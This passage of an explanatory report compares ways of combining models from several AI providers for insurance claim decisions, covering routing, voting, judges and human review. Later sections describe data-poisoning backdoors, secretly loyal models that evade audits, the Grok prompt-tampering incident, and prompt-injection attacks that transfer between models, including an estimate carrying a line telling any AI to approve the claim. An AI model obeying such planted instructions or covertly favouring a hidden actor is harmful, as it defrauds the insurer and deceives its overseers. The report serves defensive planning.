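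Chen tested four routers, which choose a model for each question, on a set of 15 models. Perfect choices would have scored 4.4 points higher than the best single model. The most successful router gained half a point, which could have been chance. Another router, the language model GPT-5-mini, received a summary of every model's strengths along with each question, but it always chose the model that was best overall.

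*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported somewhat better results. The best router was 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model in that test, and routing could match GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. OpenRouter's automatic router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, perhaps partly because it chose from its own list of models.

Li and colleagues also tested routers on 20 small models, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports the average scores. The best single model scored 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and a perfect router 91.6%. Using the best model for each dataset would have scored 73.1%, but that requires knowing in advance which model is best for each. The insurer could probably get most of a router's benefit from a short written table that assigns hail photographs to one model and injury letters to another. Staff could also read and correct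 the table.

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes on the questions it seems unsure about. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers varied too much. This was 11.4 points more accurate than sending questions on at random at the same cost. GPT-5-nano alone still cost the least per correct answer, so the cascade made sense only for a buyer who needed more than GPT-5-nano's 75% accuracy but could accept less than Opus's 92%.

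The expensive model also has to be better at the difficult questions. Ding (2026) simulated a cascade through three sizes of GPT-4.1 on hard test questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. The cascade scored at most 36%, while the middle model alone scored 40%, because the largest model was no better than the middle one.

### Count votes

In a majority vote, every model answers and the most common answer wins. Chen tested all 455 trios from the 15 models. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easy ones, because two weak models could outvote a strong one.

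Voting worked better among models of similar quality. Chen used six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%, and compared votes among three of them with votes among three answers from the best one. The mixed votes were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, with gains from 1.0 to 5.0 points depending on how Chen divided the data. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

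Voting also did worse than the best single model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote scored 84.3%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5% and three other models. But the average model scored only about 75%, so voting would have helped a law firm that didn't know which model to trust, though a firm that has tested its models needs that protection less.

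At least one model was right on 98.4% of those questions. The paper concludes that the models collectively "know" the answer but that no unsupervised rule can recover it. Both claims seem too strong. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is very weak evidence of what the models know. The trial also tested only one rule, an equal vote, which counted the weakest model as much as the strongest.

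Voting works best with answers that can match exactly, such as "pay" or "refuse". If three models each write a letter, no two letters will be the same. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, had three models correct learners' essays and tried four ways of settling cases without a majority. The best single model scored 66.0 out of 100 on the main accuracy measure. The four combinations scored between 62.5 and 66.2, and none was significantly better than that model. The models were good and bad at the same kinds of correction, so voting could add little.

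### Give better models more weight

A weighted vote counts accurate models for more. For yes-or-no questions and independent errors, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, showed that the best weight for a model that is right with probability p is proportional to

ln[p / (1 − p)],

the logarithm of its odds of being right. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. One that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. Two of the weaker models together weigh 1.69, so they can never outvote the stronger one, and the insurer may as well not pay for them.

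If the two weaker models are each right 80% of the time, their votes weigh 1.39 each and 2.77 together. They should now outvote the stronger model when they both disagree with it, so the weighted vote gives the same result as an ordinary majority. That result is wrong on 7.2% of claims, compared with 10% for the strongest model alone. In this example, the weaker models must each be right more than 75% of the time for a majority of the three to beat the strongest model. At exactly 75%, the majority is also wrong on 10% of claims.

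Equally accurate models get equal weights, so a weighted vote is most useful when the models differ in accuracy but the others combined can still outvote the best one.

These weights don't correct for shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models assess answers and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. Keeping only the best model from each of seven families lowered the number slightly, to 1.93, because the best models made mistakes on the same difficult items. It also tested several weighted votes, including one designed to allow for correlated errors. On four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between a plain majority vote and what independent votes would have achieved. On three of the four, the best single model beat every method.

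### Choose members for what they add

The insurer will usually gain more from changing which models vote than from adjusting the weight of each vote. Turkmen and colleagues proposed picking the most accurate model first, then repeatedly adding the model whose answers add the most information about the right answer, given the answers from the models already picked. They tried this with 12 models on medical questions.

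Their method chose two OpenAI models, then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. The fifth was right on only 73% of questions, ten points lower than the first, but the group as a whole was wrong on 16.3%. Ranking models purely by accuracy put four OpenAI models at the top, and a group of five chosen that way was wrong on 17.0%. The improvement is small, but it costs nothing extra per question.

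Turkmen and colleagues also tried a method that simply avoided models whose answers resembled those already in the group. This method can select bad models, because a model can differ from the others just by being wrong more often. The second model it selected was a small Llama model that was right on only 66% of questions, and the error rate of its groups levelled off at about 17.3%.

They combined the answers by looking up how often each pattern of answers had gone with each right answer in the past. Three models answering yes or no can produce only eight patterns, so the insurer could do this with 1,000 old claims. Thirteen models can produce 8,192. On a general-knowledge test with 8,000 questions to learn from, many patterns were rare or had never occurred, and using all 13 models gave an error rate of 17.1%, compared with 14.4% for four well-chosen models. Li and colleagues likewise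 found that a perfect router could do better with a small, well-chosen pool than with a larger random one.

### Vary the question

The insurer can also ask one model the same question in several ways. Rosales and Miret, who found that votes among three models scored below the best of the three, also tested this approach. They had a model write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question, then had one model answer all three and took the majority answer. On average, this vote scored 1.4 points below the best single interpretation for the GPT models, but 11.1 points above it for the Llama models.

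They concluded that varying the question works better than varying the model. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because rewording often made the individual answers worse. GPT-4 scored 80.4% on one dataset when asked the original question, and 77.9% when it voted across three interpretations. Voting also lowered its score by five points on a second dataset, but raised it by 13 on a third, which was about medical research. Current models may behave differently.

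The method seems most useful for finding unclear questions. Rosales and Miret judged a third of a sample from one popular dataset to be ambiguous. If a model's decision on hail changes when the insurer rewords the policy clause, the clause probably needs clarifying. But all the answers come from one provider, so the method doesn't protect against an outage, a ban or a manipulated model.

### Let another model judge

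A judge model reads the other models' answers and either picks one or writes its own. It is most useful when an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, it is easier to check whether a clause quoted in a refusal letter is in the policy than to write the letter.

A weak judge can throw away good answers. When Labib and colleagues had a small Qwen model decide the cases without a majority, the score was 62.5, compared with 66.1 when they used the best model's answer in those cases. Judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, so the judge should preferably come from a provider that supplied none of the answers. An attacker who controls the judge may not need to control any of the other models.

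### Require every model to agree

When refusing a valid claim is a much worse mistake than approving an invalid one, the insurer could require all three models to agree before refusing a claim. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones. The table compares the result for independent errors with the common-cause case, in which every model fails on the same 5% of claims.

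| Rule | Valid claims refused, per 1,000 | Invalid claims paid, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 100 | 100 |
| All three must refuse, independent errors | 1 | 271 |
| All three must refuse, shared flaw | 50 | 192 |

If the models' errors are independent, this rule almost eliminates wrongful refusals, but it nearly triples the number of bad claims the insurer pays. That might be acceptable for small claims, where a wrong refusal loses a customer. For a very large payment, the insurer would instead pay only if every model approves. Each added model is then another possible veto, and if one is down, no decision can go through until the insurer changes the rule.

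### Send disagreements to a person

Many organisations would rather have a person decide whenever the models differ. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) supports this. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google labelled 825 remarks that experts had already labelled, and the models' majority label was less accurate the more they disagreed. Labels varied much more between models from different providers than between models from the same provider. Asking one model to imitate different experts produced little variation.

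Models can disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree most about texts that also divide people. If the insurer's staff can't agree on the disputed claims either, the policy wording may be the problem.

Sending people only the cases where the models disagree can save a lot of time. Labib and colleagues used two judge models to assess whether 1,730 grammar corrections were as good as the official ones. The models agreed on 64% of them, and people settled the rest. The danger is that both models may agree on a wrong answer, which people then won't review.

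Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 claims, and each model is wrong on 100 of them. A person decides whenever the models disagree, and is always right.

| | Independent errors | Both fail together on 5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree, so a person decides | 180 (18%) | 95 (9.5%) |
| Models agree | 820 | 905 |
| Models agree and are wrong | 10 (1.2% of agreed answers) | 53 (5.8% of agreed answers) |

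Suppose the insurer starts in the first column and moves to the second after both providers update their models. Each model is exactly as accurate as before, but five times as many wrong decisions reach customers. The reviewers' workload falls by almost half, and each case they read still has one right answer and one wrong one. Nothing looks unusual, so a manager could easily conclude that the models have improved. An insurer choosing between these two pairs of models by how rarely they disagreed would pick the worse pair.

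The remedy is to check some of the agreed answers as well. If reviewers read 50 a day, chosen at random, they should find about four mistakes a week in the first case and about 20 in the second. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning. The insurer could therefore check extra claims of unusual kinds, such as the first few after it changes a policy.

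Models can agree on a wrong answer. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models marked about 1,000 short answers as passing or failing. They disagreed on 155 and were all wrong on another 89. A teacher who reviewed only the disagreements would have missed those 89, which were more than half of the GPT model's 154 mistakes.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models explain why pupils made mistakes in mathematics. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts. Their consensus matched the experts no better than the best single model did.

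An answer that one model repeatedly gives can be just as misleading. Ding collected 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% that Ding expected by chance. Some of the answer keys may have been faulty.

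When the models agree with each other but not with the human record, the record is sometimes wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a GPT and a Gemini model checked summaries for invented facts. When both disagreed with the dataset's label, human adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. The insurer therefore has another reason to reread the old files that every model seemed to get wrong.

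*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a warning that takes less computation because the second model doesn't write an answer. Software measures the probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer, and sends the least probable answers for review. The insurer would need a second model that makes those probabilities available. The check would still miss a mistake that both models rate as probable.

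### Compare the largest gain with the price

Before building anything, the insurer can calculate the most mistakes that a combination could avoid. In its test on 1,000 claims, no router or vote could have avoided more than 60 of A's 80 mistakes. To be safe, Chen recommends using the low end of the interval for the all-wrong rate. Here the low end was 1.2%, which raises the maximum to 68.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer £50 on average, and an answer from another model costs 10p. A vote could save at most £3,400 a day, and the extra answers from B and C would cost £200, so a trial is worthwhile. If the models were instead drafting routine emails, and a bad draft cost £2 to fix, a vote could save at most £136 a day. That is less than the extra answers would cost, so the insurer could drop the idea without testing it.

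The actual gain will usually be much smaller than the maximum. In Li and colleagues' test of small models, the best router achieved about a sixth of the gain possible with a perfect one. A sixth of 60 claims a day is ten claims, or £500 a day.

The maximum itself can be too high, because a perfect router also gets credit for lucky answers. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) describes this as an example of the "optimizer's curse", in which the option that looks best tends to have been partly lucky. To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and counted its most common result. The perfect router's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck explained little of the gain there.

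The maximum doesn't apply when a person settles disagreements. In the insurer's test, A and B gave different answers on 124 claims. One model was right on 110 of those, and both were wrong on the other 14. If a review costs £8 and the reviewer is always right, using B to check A works out as follows.

| Item | Calculation | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| A's mistakes that the reviewers correct | 59 × £50 | £2,950 |
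| Extra answers from B | 1,000 × £0.10 | −£100 |
| Reviews | 124 × £8 | −£992 |
| Net gain | | £1,858 |

Without model B, reviewers who read 124 random claims would find only about ten mistakes. The review would cost £992 and save £500. Most of model B's value here comes from identifying which claims people should check.

The insurer might add C to expose the 21 claims on which A and B still agree on the wrong outcome. Suppose C is wrong on 75 claims that A and B both get right. Reviewing those would cost £600, and C's answers would cost another £100. Each mistake that C exposed would save £42 (£50 less £8 for the review), so C would have to expose at least 17 of the 21 to cover its cost. C was right on only 15 of the 35 claims that both A and B got wrong, so it probably wouldn't expose that many.

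Chen gives a general version of this calculation for averaged estimates. If the insurer has k models, another is worth its price if k(k + 1) is at most λσ²(1 − ρ)/c, where σ² and ρ are the variance and correlation of the models' errors, c is the price of one more model, and λ is how much the insurer gains from each unit of variance removed. Because k(k + 1) grows roughly as k², cutting the price to a quarter only about doubles the number of models worth using.

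If the insurer does want a majority of three on yes-or-no questions, it needs to call the third model only when the first two disagree, because the third can't change the result when they agree. In the two cases in the disagreement table, the insurer would call the third model on 18% or 9.5% of claims and pay for 27% or 30% fewer answers overall. Similarly, Ding found that stopping once repeated answers from one model had reached a consensus used 60% fewer answers and was no less accurate. The insurer would lose the third model's opinion on claims where the first two agree, so it should still call the third model on a random sample of them.

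## Check whether manipulation of one model reaches the others

The insurer can use closed claims to estimate how often its models make unintentional mistakes on the same claims, but it learns much less from them about what happens when someone is trying to get a particular answer. That person may work inside the company that makes the model, plant material in the text the model learns from (data poisoning), or put instructions in a document that the model will read at work (prompt injection). Using several providers helps most against tampering inside one company. It helps less against text planted on the public web, which every provider may collect, or a doctored claim file, which all of the insurer's models may read.

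### Steering by a provider or an insider

Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the standing instructions for the version of Grok that answers users on X. For a few hours Grok's replies kept mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI called the change unauthorised and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), said someone had got around its review process. SpaceDaily reported that xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. xAI had explained an incident in February the same way, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

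When Grok was telling baseball fans about South Africa, people could tell something was wrong without checking a second model. A subtler problem emerged in July 2025, when users found that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. A reader might have seen nothing odd in Grok's answer alone, but could have asked Claude and ChatGPT the same question and seen where the three differed.

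A provider, or an employee acting alone, could also train a hidden preference into the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a hostile government or an executive at the AI company. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* had already warned that the leaders of AI projects might build such systems.

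Testing one model by itself may not reveal a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Auditors who questioned the models from outside using standard methods found nothing unless they already knew the politician's name.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, explains why another company's model can help. If Anthropic's model were secretly loyal to John Doe, OpenAI's probably wouldn't be, because he would have had to infiltrate both companies. Models from several companies could therefore work on the same problem, and the compromised model's answers should stand out. The author notes that this would fail if one actor infiltrated every leading company, or if one company got so far ahead that no rival's model could check its work. The author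 thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead, and so calls such checks worthwhile but "probably not a silver bullet". That worry applies less to the insurer, because a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to notice that a repair bill is too high.

The models do have to review the same claims, though. Suppose an insider has trained the insurer's main model to approve inflated estimates from one chain of garages, which sends in 20 of the day's 1,000 claims. If the standby rereads a random 50 claims a day, there is about a 64% chance that at least one comes from the chain. Over a month, the standby would reread about 30 of the chain's claims. If the insurer sorts disagreements by garage, it should notice that the same model always approves the chain's estimates when the other doesn't.

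### Material planted in training data

Providers train their models on enormous amounts of public text, so anyone who publishes a web page has some chance of influencing them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much planted text this would take. They trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents mixed into the training text. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Researchers call such a hidden response to a trigger a backdoor.

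The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At every size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, yet this didn't weaken the effect. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

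This means that choosing a bigger model may not protect a buyer. It also suggests that the same planted pages could work on several providers' models if all of them collected the pages. The experiment didn't test how often that happens, because the researchers put the documents into every training set themselves. Real providers filter their data in different ways and train their models further. When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text, a backdoor of another kind slowly weakened.

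Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards, which earlier work found harder to plant. It also thinks an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the training data. These are good reasons not to assume that 250 web pages could corrupt every leading model.

If it did happen, the insurer's test on closed claims wouldn't reveal it. None of those claims would contain the trigger phrase, so the models would behave as usual and the measured error correlation ρ would look normal. A fraudster who later typed the phrase into a claim form would activate the backdoor in every model that had learned it. Gibberish would be easy to notice, but a backdoor that made models approve the claim would be far more useful to the fraudster. Souly and colleagues didn't test that kind of backdoor.

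The insurer could also create a shared weakness itself by fine-tuning all three of its models (giving them extra training to adapt them to a job) on the same file of past claims. Anyone who can add records to that file could then manipulate all three models. When Souly and colleagues planted examples in fine-tuning data, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

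Comparing providers can expose propaganda, which needs no trigger phrase. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The American models were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, so a buyer might want to check which questions NIST chose. The comparison also couldn't reveal a slant that the American models shared. If somebody had planted false stories on the web and every company had collected them, all the models might have repeated them equally often.

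A model's slant can also depend on the language of the question. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. An insurer with Chinese-speaking customers would have missed most of this by testing only in English. Kimi's score in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1, so the two might be a poor check on each other on these subjects, even though different companies made them. These results don't show whether the slant came from the web or from the companies' own choices, but the insurer can compare models without knowing that.

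### Instructions hidden in what the models read

Suppose a garage sends an insurer a repair estimate that includes a line telling any AI model that reads it to approve the claim. The garage can do this without access to any provider or its training data. If three models vote on the claim, all three read the same line.

The best evidence on whether one such instruction works on several companies' models comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the model did what the attacker wanted and, in nearly every scenario, gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often,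 because the contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to fool, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models to fool, never worked on Opus. Contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, so these figures may overstate how easily attacks carry over. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about an earlier competition, also found that many attacks worked on models from different companies, and warned of "a risk of correlated failures across different AI systems".

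Attacks written by software can behave differently from those written by people. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), software adjusted the wording of attacks until they worked on one small Qwen model. The same wording often worked on larger Qwen models but rarely on other companies' models. A likely explanation is that the software had found quirks of the Qwen family, while human contestants wrote messages that exploit any model's tendency to follow instructions.

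Automated attacks can still harm an organisation with several providers, because the skill an attacker develops against one model can work on others even when a particular message doesn't. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an AI model to attack OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, then had it write new attacks against six other models. It succeeded within ten tries between 21.8% and 95.4% of the time.

| Attack | Tried on | Success rate |
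|---|---|---|
| Written by people, had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 | Each of the other models | 44–81% |
| Written by people, had beaten Qwen3 VL | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Written by people, had beaten Qwen3 VL | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Wording adjusted by software on a small Qwen model | Larger Qwen models | Roughly 25–36% |
| Same | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% |
| Same | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 7.7% |
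| New attacks from an AI model trained against GPT-5.6-Terra | Six other models, ten tries each | 21.8–95.4% |

If the insurer pays a claim only when two models approve it, these results suggest that a second model would stop between a fifth and just over half of the attacks that can fool the strongest model. A strong second model would stop nearly all attacks designed for a weak one. A careful attacker would therefore practise on the strongest model the insurer is likely to use. The insurer can make practice harder by limiting how often a claimant can resubmit a claim and not disclosing which models it uses.

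Adding weaker models to a majority vote can make an attack easier. Suppose a doctored estimate has a 1% chance of fooling a strong model and a 40% chance of fooling each of two weaker ones, independently. Both weaker models are fooled 16% of the time, and they then outvote the strong one. Including the cases where the strong model and one weaker model are fooled, the attack succeeds about 16.5% of the time, compared with 1% if the strong model decided alone. If the insurer instead required all three models to approve a payment, the attack could succeed at most 1% of the time, however closely the models' weaknesses were related.

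One provider's model can be much easier to manipulate than another's. NIST found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. An insurer that picked a cheap standby without testing its resistance to such instructions could be easier to attack whenever its main model went down.

Using models from different companies seems to help when the models are reasonably strong. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which mixed panels reduced the success of prompt injection much more than panels of models from one family did. The models in those experiments judged other models' answers, so the result may not apply directly to insurance claims.

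Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an AI system can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part that decides what to do. The insurer could give one model the photographs and the policy but not the garage's estimate, so that instructions in the estimate can't influence that model. A plain program could then compare the garage's price with typical prices for the same parts. These two checks might protect the insurer better than a third company's model that reads the same file as the other two.

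### Traits that pass from model to model

A hidden preference can also spread when one model learns from another's output. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can happen even when the output seems unrelated to the preference, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats wrote lists of numbers. The researchers threw out anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it was more likely to choose the cat.

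Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models starting from the same weights. Training one such model to copy the other on any subject pushes its weights in a similar direction, so unrelated traits can transfer too. The effect nearly disappeared when they trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by GPT-4o. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the related reason that the pattern carrying the preference depends partly on details specific to one model.

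Later work has weakened the rule, which makes it less reassuring for a buyer with models from separate families. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

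Transfer was more consistent across models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. A preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Companies often use this method to make a small model from their own larger one, but rivals generally can't see a closed model's full probabilities.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, and that it usually weakened or disappeared if the model's standing instructions changed after training. Feng, Springer and colleagues likewise found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that it was typically absent when they adjusted all the weights, but sometimes strong when they restricted the training. Tang and colleagues, however,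 produced the effect while adjusting all the weights of a small model. The effect seems to be real but easy to disrupt, at least when the training text is only numbers.

Ordinary text can carry a preference between companies' models more reliably. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 write short answers to everyday questions while favouring a particular person, country or religion. They then removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference. Models trained on the remaining answers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, often picked it up anyway. In one set of tests, a liking for Ronald Reagan showed up in 96% of answers from a Qwen model and 74% from a Llama model, but 6% from a newer Gemma model. Filtering for the specific preference did not reliably stop the transfer, and neither did having another model rewrite every answer.

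In most of these tests, every training example came from the biased teacher. The share of such examples mattered more than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. A provider that mixes a rival's answers into a much larger collection may therefore be fairly safe from picking up the rival's biases. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples, all from one source, is more at risk.

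These findings are another reason not to pair a model with one built from it or trained on its answers, such as an ordinary Llama model with one of DeepSeek's Llama-based models. When providers won't disclose how their models were built, about the best a buyer can do is choose models from separate families and ask whether they were trained on rivals' output. The insurer does have complete control over the data it uses for its own training. If it trains model B on model A's past decisions, B may learn A's hidden preferences along with its knowledge of insurance. Training B on decisions that human assessors made independently avoids this.

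### Count how many models an attacker has to control

How the models are combined determines how many an attacker must control. The attacker needs at least two of three models to defeat a majority vote. If each model has an independent 1% chance of being under the attacker's control in a given year, the chance of that is about 0.03%, as in the earlier example, which is about 34 times lower than the risk with one model. If each model can approve a payment alone, the attacker needs only one of the three, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, which is about three times the risk with one model.

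The last column of the table shows the case where half of each model's 1% risk comes from one event that would compromise every model, such as all the providers collecting the same planted training data.

| Arrangement | Models the attacker needs | Independent attacks | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model decides | That model | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Standby, and the attacker can't force a switch | The main model | 1.00% | 1.00% |
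| Standby, and the attacker can force a switch | Either of two | 1.99% | 1.50% |
| Split, and the attacker can resubmit until a chosen model gets the claim | Any of three | 2.97% | 1.99% |
| Majority vote | Two of three | 0.03% | 0.51% |
| All three must approve | All three | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

When the models share half their risk, the majority vote is about 17 times easier to defeat. Requiring all three to approve then adds almost no protection, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared event. The insurer would do better to add a check that the event can't affect, such as a human assessor for large payments.

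An attacker may also want to block valid claims, for example to embarrass the insurer. Requiring all three models to approve each payment best prevents fraudulent payments, but it also makes valid ones easiest to block, because the attacker needs to control only one model. The insurer can reduce this problem by sending a claim to a person when one model objects, instead of refusing it automatically.

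The attacker may be able to force a switch to the standby just by causing errors. For instance, if they know the standby is easier to fool, they could flood the main model with requests until it reaches its usage limit, then submit the doctored claim. The insurer could hold large payments until the main model is available again, or have a person approve them in the meantime.

### Protect the router and other shared software

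Using several providers usually means adding a router, and an attacker who controls the router may not need to control any model. Every claim and every answer passes through the router, which often holds the passwords for every provider's service. The attacker could change a claim before it reaches the models, send certain claims to the weakest model, or report a majority vote that never took place.

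Even a small risk in the router can outweigh the benefit of voting. If three independent models each have a 1% risk, voting reduces the total risk to 0.03%. Adding a router with a 0.1% chance of being under an attacker's control raises the total to about 0.13%, more than three quarters of it from the router. If the router's risk is also 1%, the total is about 1.03%, slightly worse than using one model without a router.

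Many organisations install the same router software, often as one component of a larger product. An attacker who slipped harmful code into an update could reach all of them at once, whichever providers they used. The insurer should therefore list the software packages its AI systems depend on, as well as the models. Before installing each update, it should test it on a separate machine that holds no real customer data or working passwords.

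Software that screens the models' inputs or outputs is another shared component. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a finding by Bowers and colleagues that 32 planted training examples were enough to backdoor a classifier that screens for harmful requests. The classifier's performance dropped so little that safety testing could miss the backdoor. If one such classifier screens requests to all three of the insurer's models, an attacker who knows the trigger could get past it for all of them. The agenda advises governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get the tools for evaluating each system from someone other than its supplier, and the insurer could do the same.

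The insurer can keep some functions out of the router. A short program on a separate computer could receive each model's answer directly and count the votes. Each provider's password could have its own spending limit, to cap the charges a thief could run up with it. The insurer could also compare the number of requests on each provider's bill with the number in the router's log.

To check whether the router is changing claims, the insurer could send 50 real claims a day directly to the models as well as through the router. If an attacker is altering 20 of the day's 1,000 claims, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one, as in the garage chain example. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so a few mismatches are normal. If the routed results are repeatedly better for the same garage or claimant than the direct results, the insurer should investigate.

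## Judge whether rival providers keep each other's advice honest

A provider can profit from its model's advice without secret tampering, by training the model to give a little weight to the company's interests as well as the customer's. If every provider does this, the insurer has no neutral model to compare the others with. Economists have studied when someone can still get good advice from several advisers who all have something to gain.

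### One adviser with something to gain

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but has to report the results truthfully. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict the guilty 30% after a complete one.

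The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, it incriminates those 30 and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works and sees that an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as not. If the judge convicts when the odds are even, all 60 go to prison.

The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, no better than acquitting everyone without an investigation, even though the prosecutor never lied. An insurer that checked every statement a model made would miss this kind of slant, because it comes from what the model leaves out.

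### Adding rivals

Advisers often reveal more when they have a rival. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) found that advisers with exactly opposed interests typically reveal everything in every equilibrium (a situation in which no adviser could do better by changing only their own behaviour). *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) shows that when the listener picks one adviser, two are enough for full information, provided each might happen to share the listener's aims. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), advisers who each promote their own proposal reveal more as their number grows, but reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many. In the laboratory experiment in *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), two advisers revealed more than one did, but still not everything.

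Competition can also make advice worse. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two drug companies whose drugs each have a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or reveal nothing.

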